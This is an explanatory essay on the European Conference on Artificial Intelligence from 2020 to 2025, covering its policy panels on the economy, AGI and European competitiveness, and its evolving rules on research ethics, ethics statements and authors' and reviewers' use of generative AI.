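CiTIUS's *ECAI 2024 will turn Santiago de Compostela into the capital* (2024) announced that the panel on the economy would include the MIT economist David Autor, Microsoft's Jeremy Rollison, and Raquel Jorge of the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. The host's later account, CiTIUS's *AI will require "creating higher-value work" capable of "better utilizing" technology* (2024), quotes only Autor and Rollison.

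Autor said that "experience that generates value" separates essential jobs from replaceable ones. (He probably said "expertise", the usual term in his research.) He compared AI to a stethoscope, which makes a doctor's knowledge more valuable but is of little use without it. Whether AI extends or devalues people's expertise depends partly on what societies invest in, so he called for investment in AI that extends it. He also urged workers to move towards work that makes better use of technology.

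He also said that carpet making in India remains unautomated because the work is cheap and precarious and nobody thinks a machine is worth the money. So low pay, as well as expertise, can protect a job from automation, at least until machines become cheaper.

Rollison, who directed Microsoft's government affairs in the EU, compared AI to electricity and the printing press. He expected countries that adapt quickly to grow faster, and said AI could help with diagnoses in Spain, where many doctors will soon retire. He also said that tasks that used to take an hour now take ten minutes. Even if that is typical, the time saved in a whole job depends on how much of it consists of such tasks. If they fill eight hours of a 40-hour week, cutting them to an hour and twenty minutes shortens the week by about 17%.

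The announced topics included the concentration of wealth and power in a few companies and countries. The only quoted remark by either man that touches on this is Rollison's call for investment so that everyone has access to the technology. Wider access would not necessarily spread power, since a company can sell its product to everyone and still be the only one that decides how it works.

### Is artificial general intelligence the right goal?

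Fredrik Heintz, the general chair of ECAI 2024, organised the panel on the next fifty years of AI. He started from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, which had dominated the field for a decade. According to the announcement on the ECAI 2024 panels page, some researchers think deep learning will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. Others think the field needs new and much more powerful methods. Heintz also asked whether AGI should be the end goal or whether there are better goals.

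The two questions are independent. Experiments may settle whether deep learning is enough to reach AGI, but the choice of a goal depends on what people want from AI. Someone could believe that AGI is close and still think it a bad target. Progress since 2024 has favoured deep learning. One sign is that AI systems reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, though mathematics is only one ability.

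Heintz also asked whether benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare their systems, are the right way to drive progress. Benchmarks make results comparable, but they also reward work that raises a score without making a system more useful.

There is no known report of the panel itself, but CiTIUS quotes two researchers on the future of AI without naming the session. Iryna Gurevych, the keynote speaker on fact-checking, said that research had until then not focused on safety and trust. Taken literally, this is too strong, since the Kraków edition a year earlier had a workshop on verifying learned systems, but it may fairly describe where most of the effort went. Ann Nowé of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel wanted researchers to publish their results so that others could check and use them. She saw the main challenges as making systems work in practice and letting them interact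 with other agents. CiTIUS does not quote either of them on AGI.

### Rules for research and for conferences

Mihalis Kritikos, a policy analyst at the Commission, was due to explain how it reviews the ethics of AI projects that apply for funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. This matters to ECAI's audience because a research group may have to satisfy the Commission's ethics reviewers even if it never has to follow the AI Act, which exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

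The process starts with a self-assessment, in which applicants identify the ethical issues their project raises. Independent experts then screen the proposals that are in line for funding and look more closely at the serious cases. They can attach conditions to the grant, and the Commission can check later whether the project meets them. Kritikos's announced subject was "ethics by design", in which researchers address ethical requirements while building a system instead of reviewing it at the end. He also planned to present guidelines, then in development, on algorithmic bias and on assessing AI's effects on fundamental rights.

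Carles Sierra of EurAI organised a panel for representatives of the major AI conferences to discuss publication ethics, new technologies in scientific publishing and ways to coordinate their policies. Coordination makes sense because researchers often send a rejected paper to the next conference, so a strict rule at one may move the problem to another. The announcement also gave the panel a much vaguer aim, to help define "geostrategies" for integrating AI into the social fabric. Other sessions in Santiago covered the history of European AI and grants from the European Research Council.

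### The closing remarks in Santiago

Senén Barro, the director of CiTIUS and president of the organising committee, argued for public money in his closing speech. He said that public funding had built the field over fifty years and that without it companies would have nothing to turn into products. He welcomed their interest, but said "we do not want companies alone to lead the way to the future", and called on researchers to mobilise their governments. The history supports his case for funding better than his case against companies leading alone, because paying for the early research doesn't by itself give the public a say in what companies do with it. That would take regulation, or public laboratories that can build large systems themselves.

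Barro also told the audience that they would not be good researchers if they ignored the ethical, legal, economic and democratic effects of AI. Sierra was more concerned with Europe's economic weakness. He thought Europe was strong in basic research but weaker at turning results into products, and he expected the EU to keep investing heavily.

Alberto Bugarín, who co-chaired the local organising committee, said the anniversary was a good moment to reflect knowledgeably and "without unjustified alarms" on responsible AI and its impact. The CiTIUS account includes no example of such alarms, so it's hard to agree or disagree with him. He could have meant warnings about the loss of human control, which Stuart Russell had defended as justified in his 2020 keynote, or newspaper headlines.

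### Can Europe keep up? The panels of 2020 and 2025

Bugarín had already organised policy panels for ECAI in 2020, when he and Ulises Cortés of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center put together the two "EU Challenges" sessions on 2 and 3 September, according to ECAI 2020's *EU Challenges* page. The Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021.

The first session was about European strategy after Horizon 2020, the research programme then ending. According to ECAI 2020's *Panel 1*, the speakers included Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, and Barry O'Sullivan, then president of EurAI. The organisers asked how Europe could increase its technical capacity, prepare for social and economic change and keep AI within ethical and legal limits.

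The questions for the second session, listed on ECAI 2020's *Holger Hoos* page, were more pointed. The panel was to discuss whether the EU was really a leader in human-centric AI, as it claimed, when its guidelines and recommendations didn't bind member states. It was also to discuss the loss of talent to other regions and how AI research should respond to events like the Covid pandemic. Cortés and Foffano, who both helped organise the two sessions, reported in *EU challenges for an AI human-centric approach* (2020) that the sessions had dealt with the future of European research and industry, and with how to retain talent and compete with other world powers.

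A third panel in 2020 compared the American, Chinese and European models of AI and asked whether there was "room for marriage" between them. ECAI 2020's *Social Development of AI* page lists the AI researcher Nuria Oliver and Cornelia Kutterer among the panellists. Kutterer worked on European government affairs for Microsoft, as Rollison did in 2024.

Holger Hoos, a panellist in 2020, moderated the main policy discussion in Bologna five years later. EurAI organised it with CAIRNE, a European network of AI researchers formerly called CLAIRE, under the title "The Future of AI in Europe and Beyond". The organisers had earlier asked whether Europe was leading, but on ECAI 2025's *EurAI & CAIRNE Event* page they took it as given that European AI lagged behind that of the United States and China despite large investments. They also wrote that it was unclear when systems built on European standards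 and values would become available.

Following from this, they asked whether Europeans should worry about depending on AI "made elsewhere", especially in the public sector, and whether Europe was on the right path and, if not, what it should do. Other questions were about AI in general, such as how to overcome the weaknesses of systems like ChatGPT, how to tell progress from hype, and why people should pursue AI at all. The organisers also asked whether research had become too uniform, with "everybody betting on the same horse". This is close to Heintz's question about deep learning, but it adds a strategic problem for Europe. If Europe backs the same methods as richer competitors, it will probably stay behind, but if it backs different ones, they may not work.

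One much-discussed answer is to pool resources in a joint European centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Hoos has long argued for one, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Silicon dreams, European realities* lists it among the questions for a panel on industrial policy. It is unknown whether the Bologna panel discussed the idea, because neither the panellists' names nor a report of what they said has been found.

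It is also uncertain whether Bologna had a panel on regulation, but it probably did not. ECAI 2025's *Schedule at a Glance* includes an "AI Regulation Panel (?)" at 10:30 on the Tuesday, and the panels on the economy, the future of AI and conference policies have question marks too. All four were on the Santiago programme, so the organisers seem to have used the previous year's timetable as a template. The menu of the ECAI 2025 website lists only the EurAI and CAIRNE event and a diversity panel, at which Chris Freeman, Tom Lenaerts, Elisa Marengo and Nardine Osman were to discuss how to make AI research more inclusive.

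The Bologna programme covered the AI Act in a tutorial on 25 October, which *Towards Adversarially Robust ML in the Age of the AI Act* (Cazzaro, 2025) announced for researchers in machine learning security. The subject suits a technical audience because the Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them, and methods for testing this still have to be worked out.

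## What ethics and generative AI rules must authors follow?

ECAI's submission rules apply even to researchers whose systems the AI Act exempts. In 2020 these rules included nothing on ethics. Since 2023 the organisers have expected every paper to respect a short list of ethical principles, and in 2024 they also had a rule on AI-generated text. An ethics statement is optional.

### How the rules changed

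ECAI's 2020 call for papers listed "Safe, Explainable, and Trustworthy AI" among its topics, and the conference's theme was human-centric AI, but the organisers set no ethical conditions for the research itself. Their rules covered originality, length and deadlines. Authors put their names on their submissions, "as usual for ECAI".

Filos-Ratsikas (2023), in *ECAI-23 joint call for papers/Workshops/tutorials*, listed double-blind reviewing and an ethics requirement among the new features for Kraków. Authors had to follow ethical research policies, which the organisers summarised as avoiding harm, being honest and trustworthy, being fair and non-discriminatory, and respecting privacy and intellectual property. The organisers also wanted to promote the codes of the computing society ACM and the AI association AAAI, and the European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity. ECAI applied the same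 principles and codes to the Kraków workshops.

In the *Call for PAIS Papers* and *Call for Demo Papers* for ECAI 2024, the organisers kept the principles but no longer named the ACM and AAAI codes. They gave the European code more weight by saying that the conference "subscribes" to it. The main call for ECAI 2025 and that year's *Call for Demo Papers* have the same ethics wording.

| | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 and 2025 |
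|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | None | Avoid harm; be honest and fair; respect privacy and intellectual property | The same |
| Codes named | None | ACM, AAAI and European code | European code |
| Ethics statement | Not mentioned | Optional | Optional |
| Who examines flagged papers | No procedure | Ethics Chair | A senior member of the programme committee |
| AI-generated text | No rule | No rule in the January call | Only if documented; polishing allowed |
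| Reproducibility | No rule | No rule | Reviewers check it; authors share code and data where feasible |

The ethical principles apply to every paper, with or without a statement, but they are worded more softly than the other rules. By submitting to the Bologna conference, authors confirmed that they accepted a list of specific policies, such as a limit of eight submissions per person and a ban on placeholder abstracts. The ethical principles appear in a separate passage about what research "should" do, not on that list.

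### A face-recognition paper under review

A hypothetical team downloads 200,000 photographs from social media without asking the people in them or the photographers, and trains a face-recognition system on them. The paper it submits to ECAI 2025 by the 6 May deadline has no ethics statement.

The statement is optional, so the paper goes to review without one. A reviewer reads how the team obtained the photographs and flags a possible violation of privacy and intellectual property. If the system makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces, the reviewer could also raise a fairness concern. Because reviewing is double-blind, the reviewer doesn't know where the authors work and can't check whether their university approved the study.

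A senior member of the programme committee then examines the flagged paper. The authors have 72 hours in late June to answer the reviews, though it is unclear whether they would learn about the flag. If the committee accepts the paper on 10 July and requires a revision, the authors have until 26 August to add a discussion of the ethical concerns and how to mitigate them. They could describe how they collected the photographs, explain the risk that someone will use the system for surveillance, and offer to remove people's pictures on request.

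They probably couldn't repeat the study with volunteers who had consented. The ECAI 2024 programme chairs, Endriss and Melo, ruled out revisions that change the essence of a paper, such as new results that nobody has reviewed, in their advice to authors on the conference site. The rule makes sense for peer review, but if the Bologna chairs applied it too, the revised paper would describe the scraping more openly and still depend on it.

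The reproducibility rules could make matters worse. The Bologna organisers asked authors to submit relevant code and data whenever feasible, and to publish them, suitably revised, if the paper was accepted. Publishing this team's data would spread the photographs further. The 50-megabyte upload limit would keep out most of the photographs, since it leaves 250 bytes for each, but the team would still have to decide whether to share them elsewhere.

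In the ECAI calls from 2023 to 2025, the only stated consequence of an ethics flag is a required revision, and ethics is not among the criteria for evaluating papers. The committee could presumably still reject a paper on ethical grounds alone, because its decisions are final. On IJCAI's page for authors, the organisers of the 2026 joint conference explicitly reserved the right to reject a submission on ethical grounds in rare situations, after advice from an Ethics Chair.

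It is also unclear what the senior committee member needs to know about ethics. The 2024 guidelines of the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), where a face-recognition paper might equally well have gone, provided for an ethics committee to handle such cases. The *Ethics Chair Handbook* of the ACL, the main association for research on language technology, sets a target of at least 150 active ethics reviewers across topics. ECAI's arrangement is quicker and may be enough if few papers are flagged, but the person who decides could be an expert on planning algorithms who has never dealt with data protection.

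### Should the statement be compulsory?

Because the statement is optional, authors with nothing useful to report can leave it out. Someone who proves a theorem about scheduling can hardly foresee who will apply it, so a compulsory paragraph on its social effects would probably be a platitude. Reviewers would spend time reading hundreds of these and might pay less attention to the few statements that matter.

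But a voluntary system relies on disclosure from authors who have a reason to keep quiet. A team that used scraped photographs, for example, would give reviewers something to flag if it wrote a frank statement. Requiring a statement would remove the advantage of keeping quiet. It would also make authors think about possible harm at least once before submitting, and those who knew about the requirement early enough might collect their data differently.

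NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, required every paper in 2020 to include a statement of its broader impact. A year later, its organisers replaced the requirement with a checklist that still prompted authors to consider possible negative effects on society and consent from people whose data they used. ECCV's organisers adapted their 2024 guidelines from another conference's version of the 2021 NeurIPS guidelines.

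One conference's reversal doesn't show that the statements had no effect. Still, a checklist seems to suit the imagined paper better than either kind of statement. A team can write a vague paragraph about responsible innovation, but it's harder to be vague about whether the people in the photographs agreed. The theorist can simply answer "not applicable".

For the 2026 joint conference, IJCAI required authors to respect ethical principles and complete a reproducibility checklist, but only recommended an ethics statement for papers on sensitive data or tasks.

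### What authors may do with generative AI

The call for Kraków went out in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, and had no rule on generated text. Under the 2024 and 2025 rule, authors may include text from an AI system only if they properly document its role in the paper. They may also use AI to polish text that people have written. *Generative AI Policies under the Microscope* (2024), a study of conference policies, found a similar attitude among computer scientists, who seemed to be exploring these tools "cautiously but actively".

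For example, a researcher who tests a chatbot on legal questions may include its answers in her paper, because the paper explains where they came from. She doesn't have to report using the chatbot to correct the English in her own paragraph, but she does have to document it if she gives the chatbot ten abstracts and pastes its survey of earlier work into her paper. Read literally, the rule might allow the pasted survey as long as she discloses it. But the organisers' only example of documented use is an experiment on AI systems, so they may have intended a narrower exception.

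The organisers didn't define polishing, so it's unclear whether the term covers using AI to turn an author's rough Italian notes into finished English paragraphs, in which the ideas are hers but few of the sentences are. The rule also covers only text, not programs or proofs that an AI system produced. The European code may close part of this gap, since it lists hiding the use of AI among violations of research integrity, according to Aalto Data Agents' *Research Integrity, Authorship & Policies*. IOS Press, which publishes ECAI's proceedings, uses the policy of Sage, a larger academic publisher, as its *Ethics Policy* and links to Sage's guidance on generative AI.

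The 2026 organisers put more emphasis on responsibility. An AI model could not be an author, and people who used one for any part of the writing were responsible for the whole paper, including plagiarism and mistakes. This is easier to enforce than a limit on generated text, because the organisers can hold authors responsible for an invented reference without proving whether AI generated it. However, IJCAI was stricter in its answers to authors' questions, where it warned that it would use detection tools and reject papers "found to be written by LLMs" (large language models) without a full review.

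### Can anyone check?

The ECAI calls do not mention detection tools. A reviewer may notice an invented reference or a sentence that a chatbot addressed to its user, but carefully edited generated text looks much like human writing that a chatbot has polished, so the organisers mostly have to trust authors to document how they used generative AI.

In a discussion that AIhub (2024) published two months before the Santiago meeting, Carles Sierra, who organised the 2024 panel on conference policies, said that some published papers included text that a language model had generated and no human had checked. He wanted conferences to check more than the format of final versions, but admitted that this would add work and cost.

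Detection tools can reduce the work, but they also flag papers that followed the rule. If 5% of the 2,667 full papers submitted to Bologna broke the rule, a tool that caught 80% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag about 107 papers that broke the rule and 25 that didn't. Nearly one flag in five would be false. If only 1% of the papers broke the rule, more than half of the flags would be false.

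ICLR (2025), another machine learning conference, therefore has a sensible arrangement. It relies on senior committee members to identify problems and uses detection tools to help sort papers. It desk-rejects papers whose authors extensively used a language model without disclosing it, and treats invented references as a violation of its code of ethics.

### What reviewers may do

ECAI's calls for papers contain no rule on whether reviewers may use AI. The closest guidance is in the ECAI 2024 advice to authors, where Endriss and Melo described "clear signs of having been computer-generated" as typical of an unprofessional review. They had instructed senior committee members to give little weight to superficial reviews, so a generated review might not influence the decision, but they announced no penalty for the reviewer. They also said "Hard no" to authors using ChatGPT to embellish emails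 to the chairs, because the long-winded letters only slowed them down.

Submissions to ECAI are confidential, so arguably a reviewer may not paste one into a public chatbot. The organisers of the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track made reviewers promise not to write their reviews with AI tools, also because submissions were confidential. Reviewers who broke the promise risked having their own submissions to the track desk-rejected.

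### Whom the organisers actually rejected

By the start of the rebuttal phase in June 2024, Endriss and Melo had desk-rejected about 7.5% of submissions, or roughly 176 papers. Only a few were out of scope or below basic scholarly standards, and the rest broke a formal rule in the call for papers. Authors could not appeal.

Most of these authors had made honest mistakes. Some had accidentally revealed their identity, while others had linked to online material instead of uploading it with the paper. Endriss and Melo gave two reasons for the ban on links. They had seen authors change or remove online material during the review, and an author might use a link to find out who the reviewers were.

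A significant number of cases were attempted fraud, mainly submitting the same paper to several conferences at once. The chairs regarded this as an attempt to exploit luck in reviewing. If acceptance depended only on luck and each conference accepted 23% of papers, a paper sent to two conferences would have a 41% chance of getting into at least one. ECAI may share submissions with other conferences to find duplicates, and the chairs were considering additional sanctions for the worst offenders.

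Endriss and Melo did not report how many papers, if any, they rejected for undocumented AI text. ECAI's organisers also don't appear to have published the number of ethics flags for any edition, so outsiders can't tell whether the procedure affects dozens of papers a year or none.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML, a machine learning conference, desk-rejected 497 papers that year, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers had broken its rules on using language models. These reviewers had submitted the rejected papers and were required to review in return. ECAI's organisers could threaten the same penalty, since they may also call on authors to review.
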